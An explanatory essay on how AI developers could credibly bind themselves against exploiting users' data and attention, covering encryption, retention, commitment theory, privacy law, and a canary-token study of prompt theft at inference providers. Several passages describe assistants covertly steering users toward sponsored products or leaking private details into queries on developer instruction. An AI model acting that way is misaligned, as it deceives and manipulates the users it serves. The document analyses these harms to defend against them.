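# How AI developers can credibly bind themselves against exploiting users

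## How a user's data and attention pass through an AI service

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. People reach the assistant through an app or a website. The largest models need far more computing power than a phone has, so they run in data centres, and whatever a person types is sent there. The company that trains the model (the developer) usually runs the service too. Whoever controls the machines (the operator) may be the developer or a cloud company that rents machines to the developer.

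People tell assistants things they might otherwise tell only a doctor or a bank, and they often act on the answers. This allows the developer to exploit them, meaning to use their data or attention for its own gain in ways they did not agree to, or would reject if they saw them. Developers publish promises not to do this, but most are stated policies that the developer is still technically able to break. Lawyers and engineers have devised ways to remove some of that ability, each of which acts at a particular point on a message's path through the service.

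### From the app to the model

Suppose a person types into an AI assistant's app that they have a lump on their neck and a scan in two weeks, and asks whether they should borrow $10,000 now in case they have to stop working.

The app encrypts the message before sending it, a step called encryption in transit. Encryption scrambles readable text, or plaintext, so that only someone with the right key (a long secret number) can restore it. Some keys come in pairs: anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it. The app and the service use methods like this to agree on a temporary key for their exchange. The owner of a café's wifi network can see that the phone is exchanging data with the assistant's servers, but can't learn anything about the lump.

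That protection usually ends at the gateway, which decrypts the message, checks the account and hands the request to a free machine. Whoever administers the gateway can read or copy the text there. This can happen without bad intent. Apple's description of its cloud AI system, *Private Cloud Compute*, gives the example of a machine that distributes incoming traffic and may record thousands of user requests wholesale while engineers are troubleshooting. Some of the equipment may also belong to other firms. For OpenAI's business products and its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models), the company's *Sub-processor list* (2026) names Cloudflare for content delivery and Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and several others for cloud infrastructure.

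The model server then runs the trained model on the user's input to produce an answer, a step called inference. The service typically adds standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the user normally does not see. Software on the server splits the combined text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into numbers, and multiplies those numbers by the model's weights, the billions of values set during training. The program that splits the text handles the plaintext directly, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025).

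This step cannot use a prompt under ordinary encryption, because encryption destroys the patterns that the arithmetic depends on, and multiplying the encrypted prompt by the weights would produce noise. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats full decryption as a requirement of inference, since methods for computing on encrypted data were not yet fast enough for models of this size. Apple likewise concluded that inference is incompatible with end-to-end encryption, in which only the people talking hold the keys. Messaging services such as iMessage can use end-to-end encryption because the company's servers only carry the messages, whereas with an assistant the company's own machine is one of the two ends of the conversation.

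During inference, the prompt is readable in the memory of a server that the operator controls. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for private AI services, states that a company running its own hardware and software can read everything in plaintext, whatever other security it has installed. It adds that if the company rents a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a cloud firm's real one), the cloud firm can also examine that machine's memory from outside. Protecting data while a program is working on it is called encryption in use. This requires special equipment, mainly a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a running program and encrypts its memory to protect it from the machine's own operator.

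### What stays behind

The answer travels back the way the question came, and copies of both remain. Services generally encrypt these stored copies. Encryption at rest protects them from outsiders, such as a thief who steals a disk, but it does not restrain a company that holds the key. A company can therefore encrypt users' data and still let its staff read it. Anthropic tells users of its consumer products that it encrypts their data both in transit and at rest. In the same notice, it says that designated staff may read conversations when they need to enforce its usage policy, and that employees may see a chat that a user has agreed to share as feedback.

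Some copies sit in the user's chat history and others in logs, the running records that engineers keep in order to find faults. Logs are easy to forget about. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek left a database open to the internet, the security firm Wiz found more than a million log lines in it, chat history included, as Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, recounts. (Mortensen founded a company that sells private inference, and so has an interest in the example.)

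How long the copies last depends on settings that few people will have studied. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI erases it within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Even in temporary chat modes meant to leave no history, OpenAI may keep a chat for up to 30 days, and Google keeps one for 72 hours.

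Many assistants also have a memory. The service may save a note from the message about the lump, perhaps that the user is waiting for a scan, fears losing income and is considering a loan, and give that note to the model in later conversations about other subjects. Information from the note can also reach companies that didn't receive the original chat. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of six American developers' privacy policies, quotes OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT can use memories to inform the queries it sends to outside search companies.

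Automated systems also check conversations for misuse and pass some of them to people. The message about the lump would probably not be flagged, but a system still examines it and could flag it by mistake. At OpenAI, authorized staff and contractors may open a chat to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, or to improve the models if the user has not opted out. Google's reviewers may see chats for protective purposes even when the user has switched off activity saving. Flagged conversations are also kept longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists retention periods of two years for a flagged conversation and seven years for the scores its safety systems assigned to it. Some large customers get different terms. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI previewed an automated review for API customers that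 reports the type of risk to its staff without showing them the text.

King and colleagues found that all six developers appeared to train on consumer chats by default, though they had to infer this for Amazon from a notice in the chat window because its written policies did not address the matter. Their snapshot dates mostly from May 2025, but OpenAI still trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even after a user opts out, clicking thumbs up on one answer may allow OpenAI to train on the entire conversation. Business customers' data is excluded unless they opt in. Neither deleting a chat nor changing a setting removes it from a model that has already learned from it. Anthropic, for example, excludes deleted chats only from future training.

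Developers often detach a chat from the user's account before using it for training or human review. This gives limited protection because people identify themselves in what they write. King and colleagues cite reporters who spoke to contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

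If the service shows ads, the user's data passes last through the advertising system. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that software chooses an ad to show below an answer based on the current conversation and, if the user allows personalization, past chats and memory. OpenAI bars ads next to conversations about personal health, which should cover the message about the lump, but it allows some financial advertisers, so a later question about loans alone might prompt a lender's ad. Advertisers receive only total views and clicks, so nobody at the lender reads the conversation, even though it helped the lender advertise to the user.

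### Data and attention

A developer can misuse what a person wrote only if it has access to the text. A person or program has to read a user's message about a lump, for example, before improperly adding it to a profile or training set or passing it to an insurer.

A developer can misuse a person's attention just by controlling what the model says. For example, a service might keep no logs, have no memory feature and give staff no access to conversations, but use a system prompt to make the model praise one lender whenever borrowing comes up. A user then takes out a worse loan, and the developer collects a commission from the lender without ever knowing that the user exists.

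In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search page or a chat assistant. They marked a fifth of the books as sponsored at random, so which books the assistant promoted did not depend on any information about the reader. When the search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When the researchers instructed the assistant to promote those books, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of that group reported noticing any bias. The stakes were low, since most participants took a dollar when offered one in place of their book, and people may be more careful about a loan. But the experiment shows that an instruction to the model is enough to change what people choose.

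This difference determines which remedies can work. Running the model on the user's own device, computing on encrypted data and sealing the server's memory all protect data by cutting off access to the text, but none of them alters a model that its developer has trained or instructed to favour a lender. To guard against that bias, a user needs some check on the model's instructions and training, or on the developer's reasons for slanting them. The bias is also harder to recognize than a leak. An engineer can in principle trace how a message leaked, but a recommendation that suits the lender may suit the borrower too. A single answer is seldom enough to tell whose interest produced it.

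The two kinds of exploitation overlap when a developer uses its control over the model's behaviour to get users' data. In *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considers an assistant that can search the web and send messages. Even if its developer had no way to read data on the server, it could program the assistant to put a user's private details into the queries it sends to the developer's own search engine. Green thinks that private inference probably protects data from the company running the machines, as its makers claim, but he knows of no cryptographic tool that protects people from what the designer instructed the model to do.

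### Policy and design

Green writes that the point of cryptography has for decades been to replace "I promise not to look" with "I can't." Server maintenance illustrates the difference. Engineers usually log in to a server remotely with SSH, a tool that gives them a command line on the machine and, with high enough privileges, access to whatever is in its memory. A company can forbid staff to log in to machines that handle users' messages, but, as Mortensen points out, they still can. An engineer may break the rule during an outage, next year's management may change it, or a criminal may steal an engineer's password.

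Alternatively, the company can build a server that its staff cannot log in to. Apple did this for Private Cloud Compute by leaving out remote access and debugging tools. Instead of general logging, it allowed only a fixed set of measurements to leave the machine. This makes faults harder to diagnose. Most consumer assistants still rely on the first approach, with access controls and audit records. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI wrote that it was developing features to keep data private even from its own employees, with exceptions for the most serious risks.

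But users have only the company's word that there is no login. A phone can check this claim with two more tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a sound method, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. A digital signature uses a key pair in the opposite direction from encryption. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A chip in the server can then sign a statement giving the hash of the software the server is running. The user's phone compares that hash with those of published programs, which outside researchers can examine for hidden logins, and refuses to send the message if it finds no match.

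Each link in this chain can fail. A signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true, and a hash identifies a program but does not show that anyone competent has read it. The design can also change, since a company that wrote software without a login can write a new version with one. Under Apple's arrangement, phones would accept the new version only after Apple had entered it in a public record, so Apple could still change the design, but only publicly. At every stop on the path, the question is whether a developer can remove its own power to exploit the user, or at least make any use of that power so visible and so damaging to itself that the user no longer has to rely on its promise. This question applies to what the model says as much as to what the servers store.

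## Commitment theory and what it means to tie one's hands

A commitment problem arises when people distrust a promise because whoever makes it will later gain by breaking it. Economists and political scientists studied the problem for decades before AI assistants existed, mostly in connection with inflation, supply contracts and war. Their work explains why a sincere promise may not be enough and what a developer could do to make one believable.

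### Why sincere promises fail

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. Suppose it announces that it will never pay for dams there. People can see that if enough houses go up anyway, the government's best course will be to protect them. So they build the houses, and then the government builds the dams. The announcement may have been sincere, and each later decision was sensible when the government made it. Patents pose a similar problem. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it, but a government that allowed this would soon see fewer inventions.

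Economists call such plans time-inconsistent, because the best plan at the outset stops being the best once other people have acted on it. In the two-period version of Kydland and Prescott's model, people decide what to do in the first period partly by guessing the government's policy in the second. By the second period, those decisions can't be changed, so a policymaker who then picks the best available policy ignores how the expected policy affected them. Kydland and Prescott stress that this policymaker need not be stupid, evil or short-sighted. People also don't have to predict policy perfectly, as long as they have some idea of how the government will react.

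The developer of an AI assistant is in a similar position. Before people sign up, it benefits from promising never to use their conversations for advertising, because the promise attracts users. Two years later it holds millions of conversations about debts, illnesses and marriages. Since users have already shared this information, using it for advertising may now look like the best decision available. People who expect this will tell the assistant less or pay less for it, so the developer would have been better off if it had been unable to break its promise.

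But this gives a developer a reason to bind itself only if users expect to be exploited. If people hand over their data anyway, because they haven't thought about it or have no better alternative, the developer gains little by giving up the power to exploit them. It will probably do so only under pressure from competitors, large customers or the law.

### Removing an option and raising its price

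After 1945 the United States needed other countries to believe that it would go to war to defend its interests around the world. According to Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the economist Thomas Schelling supplied a theory of how a state could make such threats credible. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that people can gain by giving up freedom of choice, provided that they cannot regain it and the other side knows this. An army that has burned the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who knows the bridge is gone will expect it to fight. A time lock on a bank vault works similarly. The manager can't open the vault before morning, so a robber who knows about the lock has no reason to threaten the manager at night. Likewise, if a developer's engineers can't read users' messages, a criminal gains nothing by bribing them for those messages.

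Most of Schelling's essay is about getting the better of an opponent, but he also discusses promises, which people need whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. He points out that corporations have a legal right to be sued. Few people would lend money to a company they could not sue, so this right gives the company the power to make a promise.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a threat or commitment credible. The leader can tie hands by creating audience costs, such as voters' anger, which arise only if the leader fails to follow through. The leader can also sink costs by spending money in advance, for instance on mobilizing troops. A leader whose hands are tied in Fearon's sense can still back down and face the audience costs, whereas Schelling's burnt bridge makes retreat impossible. People often use "tying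 one's hands" for both Fearon's and Schelling's kinds of commitment, meaning any action that makes breaking a promise later either impossible or more harmful to whoever made it.

The difference between being punished for breaking a promise and being unable to break it can matter a lot to users. A chief executive who vows on television never to sell users' conversations has tied her hands in Fearon's sense, but she can still sell them, and may do so if a buyer offers more than the scandal would cost. If the company never stored the conversations, she has nothing to sell. In a similar example from Schelling, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless to both of them.

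Sinking costs restrains a developer less than tying its hands does. A developer that spends $100 million on a privacy laboratory may show that it is serious at the time, but it will be just as tempted to misuse data the next year. If misusing data would make the laboratory worthless, however, the laboratory serves as what Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, called a hostage, something valuable that one side puts at risk to support a bargain.

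Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) analyses a supplier who needs special equipment to serve one customer. The supplier cannot recover the cost of the equipment if the customer cancels, so it charges more to cover the risk. A customer who agrees to forfeit that cost upon cancelling gets a lower price. In Williamson's model, this arrangement works fully only if the supplier receives the whole amount. But the supplier may then provoke a cancellation or exploit a technicality to collect it. Williamson jokes that a king who loves two daughters equally, and must send one as a hostage merely to prove his good faith, should send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. Developers face the same choice between penalties that someone can collect and penalties that no one can. A penalty payable to users would compensate them but might encourage false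 claims. Damage to the developer's brand deters the developer without giving anyone a reason to invent a breach, but it doesn't compensate victims.

In *Discretion, Institutions, and the Problem of Government Commitment* (1991), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle distinguished promises that are credible because the promiser will still want to keep them when the time comes from those that are credible because the promiser no longer has any discretion. Users who rely on a developer's motives have to guess at its future finances, managers and rivals. If the developer has given up its discretion, they can instead examine the mechanism that binds it, though this may be no easier.

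### When a promise holds

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the sociologist Raub (2009) models the problem as a game between two people. The first decides whether to trust the second, who then decides whether to honour that trust or abuse it. The second player gains more by abusing it, and both know this, so the first refuses to trust and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Raub then lets the second player post a hostage, something that player loses by abusing the trust. If the hostage is worth more to the second player than the extra gain from abuse, that player will honour the trust. The first player can work this out and so cooperates, which makes the hostage worth posting.

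Abusing trust in this game always costs the player the hostage, but a developer may hope that nobody finds out. Let G be what the developer gains by breaking a promise, L what it loses in customers, fines and lawsuits if people discover the breach, and p the probability that they do. A developer that cares only about money will keep the promise if

G ≤ p × L

Suppose a developer has promised not to use conversations to target ads. It could make $40 million by doing so secretly, but would lose $200 million if discovered. (These figures are invented.) It will keep its promise if it thinks the chance of discovery is 20% or more. At 5%, the expected loss is only $10 million, so it will break the promise.

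Much of L usually consists of future business. Suppose that users' trust brings in a profit of R each year, and that one discovered breach ends this from the following year on. Next year's dollar is worth less to the developer than today's, and the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much less. The lost profits are then worth δR + δ²R + δ³R and so on, which adds up to δR/(1 − δ). The promise holds if

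G ≤ p × δR/(1 − δ)

If R is $50 million, a δ of 0.8 gives the $200 million loss assumed above, and a δ of 0.5 gives a loss of $50 million.

A firm that is short of money behaves as though its discount factor, δ, were low. It may need cash this month to pay its staff, and profits five years away mean little to owners who doubt the firm will last that long. If a firm with a discount factor of 0.8 has a 62.5% chance of surviving each year, its effective discount factor is 0.8 × 0.625, or 0.5. Its reputation is then a quarter as strong a deterrent to a breach, even if customers trust the firm as much as ever.

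Research on other industries supports this. *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) showed in theory that debt can make a firm's promise of high quality less credible, although it may do the reverse for firms whose assets would sell well in liquidation. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* found that airlines' quality, measured by punctuality and mishandled baggage, fell when they were in financial distress and recovered somewhat in bankruptcy. AI companies are probably more tempted to economize on privacy than airlines are on baggage handling, because passengers notice a missing suitcase, whereas people may never learn that an AI company has misused their conversations.

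A technical restraint adds another term. Let K be the cost of undoing it, which might include rewriting software, replacing servers or attacking the company's own hardware. The developer has to pay K before it can exploit anyone, whether or not people later find out, so the promise holds if

G ≤ p × L + K

The table shows the right-hand side of this formula, in millions of dollars, when L is 200. The promise holds wherever that amount is at least G, which is 40.

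| Chance of discovery (p) | K = 0 | K = 15 | K = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 (fails) | 25 (fails) | 45 (holds) |
| 15% | 30 (fails) | 45 (holds) | 65 (holds) |
| 30% | 60 (holds) | 75 (holds) | 95 (holds) |

Neither a 15% chance of discovery nor a restraint that costs $15 million to undo is enough to make the promise hold on its own, but the two together are. If the firm runs short of money and L drops to $50 million, the promise holds in only two of the nine cases, both with K at $35 million. The firm cannot discount K because it has to pay it up front. This is a strong argument for technical restraints, which keep working even when a developer has stopped caring about its reputation.

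Some restraints work mainly by raising p. Schelling uses the journalist Walter Lippmann's example of a jewellery shop's plate-glass window, which anyone can break easily but not quietly. Apple's public record of its server software works the same way. Apple could easily write a version that copies users' messages, but it could not use that version without being noticed.

The formula overstates the strength of technical restraints in one respect, because the developer pays K only once to build a secret way in and can then use it every year. A gain of $40 million a year soon outweighs a single payment of $35 million. But the chance of discovery also accumulates, and at 5% a year it reaches about 40% over ten years.

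The gain from cheating can also grow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which would make such conduct difficult or impossible. One obstacle is that penalties which look large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Another is that a country's intentions can change, either because new leaders take over or because the same leaders change as their power grows.

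Companies face both problems. A start-up with ten thousand users would earn little by selling their conversations, but could earn a great deal with a hundred million users. By then it may also have a new owner who never made the original promise. K restrains the new owner as much as the old one, but a K large enough to stop the start-up may be too small to stop the larger company.

The model also leaves out people who keep their word because they think they should, and employees whose interests differ from their employer's. An engineer who wants to read a former partner's chats may not care how much a scandal would harm the company.

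### Four tests

The model suggests four questions to ask about any safeguard against exploitation:

1. Does it remove the developer's option to exploit users, or only make that option costly?
2. Can outsiders see it?
3. Who can reverse it?
4. Does it cover the harm that matters?

Removing an option amounts to making K so large that no plausible gain would outweigh it. Few technical restraints go this far, because someone can usually rewrite the software or tamper with the machine. It is often more useful to ask how much that would cost.

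Outsiders need to see the safeguard to have any reason to trust it, and they need to be able to see any breach of it, because otherwise p is low. Schelling notes that people who cannot observe what they care about often settle for something related that they can observe, as when an employer pays a salesman by sales instead of effort. Similarly, an auditor can easily check that a developer has a written privacy policy and trains its staff in it, but neither fact is much evidence of what the staff do.

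Another of Schelling's examples shows why it matters who can reverse a safeguard. A buyer wants to persuade a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him, so he makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. But the seller can offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third person with nothing. The bet binds the buyer only as long as the third person refuses to deal. Similarly, if a developer and its auditor can jointly switch off a safeguard, users depend on the auditor to refuse. Requiring the consent of many independent parties makes the safeguard harder to switch off, just as the buyer's bet would be harder to undo if he made it with many people.

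It matters which kinds of exploitation a commitment covers, because a safeguard for users' data may do nothing to protect their attention. It might even make other exploitation more likely, since a developer that can no longer profit from stored chats has more reason to replace that income with a lender's commission.

The time lock on the bank vault does well on three of these tests. It removes the option of opening the vault before morning, the bank can post a sign to let robbers know, and the manager can't reverse it overnight. But it does not protect the cash in the tills or stop the manager from embezzling in the afternoon.

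### Costly signals in AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied some of this theory to AI. It examined how governments and companies can reveal their intentions through costly signals, meaning statements or actions that will hurt them if they back down. Its four kinds of signal match those in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), which extended Fearon's pair by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether the final cost depends on what the sender does later. The last column of the table adds a possible equivalent for a promise about users' data.

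| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example from AI | Possible equivalent for user data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | A public vow never to sell conversations |
| Sunk | In advance, with no refund | Large investments in testing facilities | Building a privacy laboratory |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Sustained verification of AI systems | Paying outside inspectors every year |
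| Reducible | In advance, but it can recover the cost | Investment in models that are easier to interpret | A deposit returned in stages if inspectors find no breach |

CSET looked at three cases: military AI, government support for "democratic AI" (which includes commitments to privacy and data protection), and companies' release of large language models. Most of its examples would increase the penalty for breaking a promise but not prevent anyone from breaking it. A developer that publicly commits to testing its models can still skip the tests. This matters less for CSET's purpose because a signal of intentions only has to change what others believe. Users also need the developer to actually be bound, and a signal may reassure them even when it doesn't restrain the developer.

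Experiments on such signals have mostly measured how much people believe them. Quek found that all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected how the members judged another side's resolve. How credible the members found the signals varied with their views on foreign policy. These studies concern international disputes, and they did not test whether senders kept their word. If users of AI services differ in a similar way, the number who trust a privacy promise is poor evidence of how well it binds the developer.

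CSET also warns that transparency can conflict with privacy and security. Letting inspectors into a data centre makes a broken commitment easier to discover, but the inspectors might see users' messages or learn how to break in.

### The case against binding

A developer that binds itself may be unable to correct its mistakes. Suppose it arranged for users' phones to accept only one version of its server software forever. It could never introduce a version that copied users' messages, but it also couldn't fix a security flaw that let criminals copy them. So the developer needs some way to update the software, and it could use an update to break its promise.

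Kydland and Prescott's advice for governments offers a partial solution. They recommend simple rules, so that everyone notices a violation, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggest that new rules on taxes and the money supply take effect only after two years. A developer could similarly give users notice before changing its software. But the most urgent security repairs have to happen within hours, and a dishonest developer would abuse an exception for emergencies. Publishing even the urgent changes would not prevent this abuse, but it would let outsiders discover it afterwards.

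There is also a case for waiting to commit. *Dynamic commitment and imperfect policy rules*, a Federal Reserve working paper, points out that a government that does not commit today can still do so tomorrow. In its model, the option to wait favours whatever arrangement is already in place, and greater uncertainty strengthens this effect. AI is changing quickly, so a developer could reasonably fear locking in a design that will soon be obsolete. But it could give the same reason every year while its store of conversations keeps growing. The same result also gives a developer that has already bound itself a reason to stay bound.

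Penalties can fall on honest developers too. In a fuller version of Raub's model, a person can lose a hostage through bad luck, without having abused anyone's trust, so people will refuse to post a hostage that is too valuable. For an AI developer, the bad luck might be a leak that looks deliberate. With the invented figures used earlier, a 2% annual chance of wrongly losing $200 million would cost an honest developer $4 million a year on average. Raising L therefore makes cheating less attractive but also makes the promise more expensive.

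Binding can also work against users. Leskelä observes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that the ability to make credible commitments helps parties cooperate but also makes their threats more effective. For example, a developer could design its service so that nobody can move their chat history to a rival, then tell customers who complain about a price rise that it cannot help them leave.

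Some developers can't afford to bind themselves. In Raub's model, posting a hostage shows that someone is reliable only if it costs reliable people less than unreliable ones. If a company's ability to pay for a signal depends mostly on its wealth, the signal is evidence of wealth. A large developer can pay for custom servers, yearly inspections and a deposit, while an equally honest start-up may be able to afford none of them. Cheap technical restraints could help the start-up, which has little reputation or money to put at risk but might still be able to give up access to its users' data. Without such restraints, it is like Schelling's contractor, who has no assets to pay damages and whose promise is hard to believe even if the courts would enforce it.

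## Promises backed by law, contract, inspection and ownership

Laws, contracts and inspections make it riskier for a developer to break a promise to its users, either by adding penalties or by making a breach more likely to be discovered. Ownership rules are instead meant to put people in charge who will be less tempted to break those promises.

### Deception law in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. A developer's privacy policy matters there mainly because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. But a vague privacy policy is safer for a company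 than a precise one because it makes fewer promises that the company could break.

The law also limits how a company can escape an old promise. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised not to share customers' details but rented that information to marketers. It then rewrote its policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. In 2004 the FTC treated the retroactive change itself as an unfair practice, and the settlement required Gateway to get customers' consent before sharing data collected under the old policy. The FTC extended this reasoning to AI in a 2024 guidance post, *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*, warning that a company may break the law if it starts training AI on customers' data and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive amendment.

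The FTC and state attorneys general enforce these rules. Individuals cannot sue under the federal act, but many states have consumer laws that let them. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The FTC can also take away what a company gained. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models developed using customers' photos. Having to delete a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to train could be worse for an AI developer than most fines.

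Law can restrain a company that no longer has a reputation to protect. The online shop Toysmart promised never to share customers' information, then went bankrupt in 2000 and offered its customer list for sale. The FTC sued, and the list was eventually destroyed. But Toysmart had advertised the sale in a newspaper. If a developer quietly added chats to a training set, the FTC would probably learn of it only from an employee, a journalist or a leak.

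A developer can also change its policy lawfully. Anthropic used to tell consumers that it would not train on their Claude chats, with exceptions such as feedback and conversations flagged for safety review. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on these chats unless users opted out, and it gave existing users until early October to choose. TechCrunch reported that the notice had a large "Accept" button and, below it in smaller print, a switch already set to allow training. If users allowed training, Anthropic would keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Business customers' data stayed out of training.

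Anthropic announced the change in advance and applied it only to new chats and to old ones that users resumed, which makes it very different from Gateway's. Still, Anthropic was able to replace its earlier promise by its own decision, and someone who had chosen Claude because of that promise could only opt out or leave. They also had to notice that adding one message to an old conversation could make that conversation available for training.

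### Purpose limitation in the European Union

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must specify its purposes when it collects personal data, and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. This rule, called purpose limitation, applies even if the company never promised anything. To decide whether a new use is compatible, the company has to consider factors such as how closely it relates to the original purpose, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the people concerned. For example, if someone asks an assistant about a lump on their neck, selling the conversation to an insurer is clearly outside the original purpose of answering the question.

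Training is less clear-cut. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, many of them written long before anyone expected this. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest. Meta had announced its plan and let people object. Training on private conversations about health would be harder to justify, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection, but the Cologne case shows that using data for a new purpose can be lawful without each person's consent.

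National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR. They can demand records, inspect premises and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also complain to an authority or sue for compensation. The company must be able to show that it complied, so an investigator can start by asking for that evidence. However, someone usually has to suspect a breach before an investigation begins, and the records come from the company.

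A developer can rewrite its own policy but not the GDPR. Legislators can still amend the GDPR, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes, including one to confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI.

### Zero data retention contracts

Business customers can often negotiate stronger terms than consumers get. One is zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed a request. A customer can sue a provider that breaks this term, or take its business elsewhere. The provider normally can't change the contract on its own before it expires, although it may decline to renew it. A court can also order the provider to keep data it would otherwise delete. People who use the customer's app are usually not parties to the contract and may not know it exists.

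The main weakness of ZDR is that the customer cannot see what the provider deletes. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested this from outside between July and November 2026. Its researchers put fake secrets, known as canary tokens, into about two million prompts sent to AI services. Some were unique web addresses. Others were working keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which recorded every attempt to use them.

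Each secret existed in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have got it from there. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that Dragos could then look up the model, route and privacy setting for that request. It was harder to find where along the route the secret had leaked. Many customers use an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes as a single interface that passes requests to many inference providers, the companies that run the models. A provider or reseller may forward the request again.

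Dragos mapped these routes by including an image link in each request, so that any system that opened the link revealed its address. It also sent slightly broken requests. Each company along the route wrapped its own error message around the one it received from the next, which exposed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found that several hundred included a system it could not identify. A customer on one of those routes could not have signed a contract with everyone who handled its prompts.

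### Theft and broken promises

Dragos found signs that intruders had stolen data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the researchers detected the largest breach. They had planted a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short periods in late October, sending each key in one request to one provider. The thief took every request from those periods and tested some keys within hours. Secrets sent to two of the three providers turned up on the same rented server, so one attacker seems to have broken into both. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3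 hacked providers*, 2026).

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos inferred from this that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, the attacker could have taken every prompt even if the provider deleted them all on schedule. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag. Those providers may still have kept to their ZDR terms, since an intruder can copy a prompt while the provider is using it. A ZDR contract reduces what an intruder can find in storage but does little to prevent the copying of live traffic.

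Other leaks happened without a break-in. On a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers turned on logging and collected customers' prompts. One seller, on a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed in login attempts by hand. At least one planted key had reached this marketplace through a router that was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

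Dragos also found that a Chinese AI laboratory, which it did not name, had opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the privacy settings made no visible difference. Requests sent to American companies hosting the laboratory's models set off the same system. Someone posted one secret link in a chat on the Chinese workplace app Feishu 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. They might have had only a stored list of links, and the people who opened the link may have been looking into Dragos's complaint, but in either case somebody had kept at least part of the prompt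 for more than three weeks.

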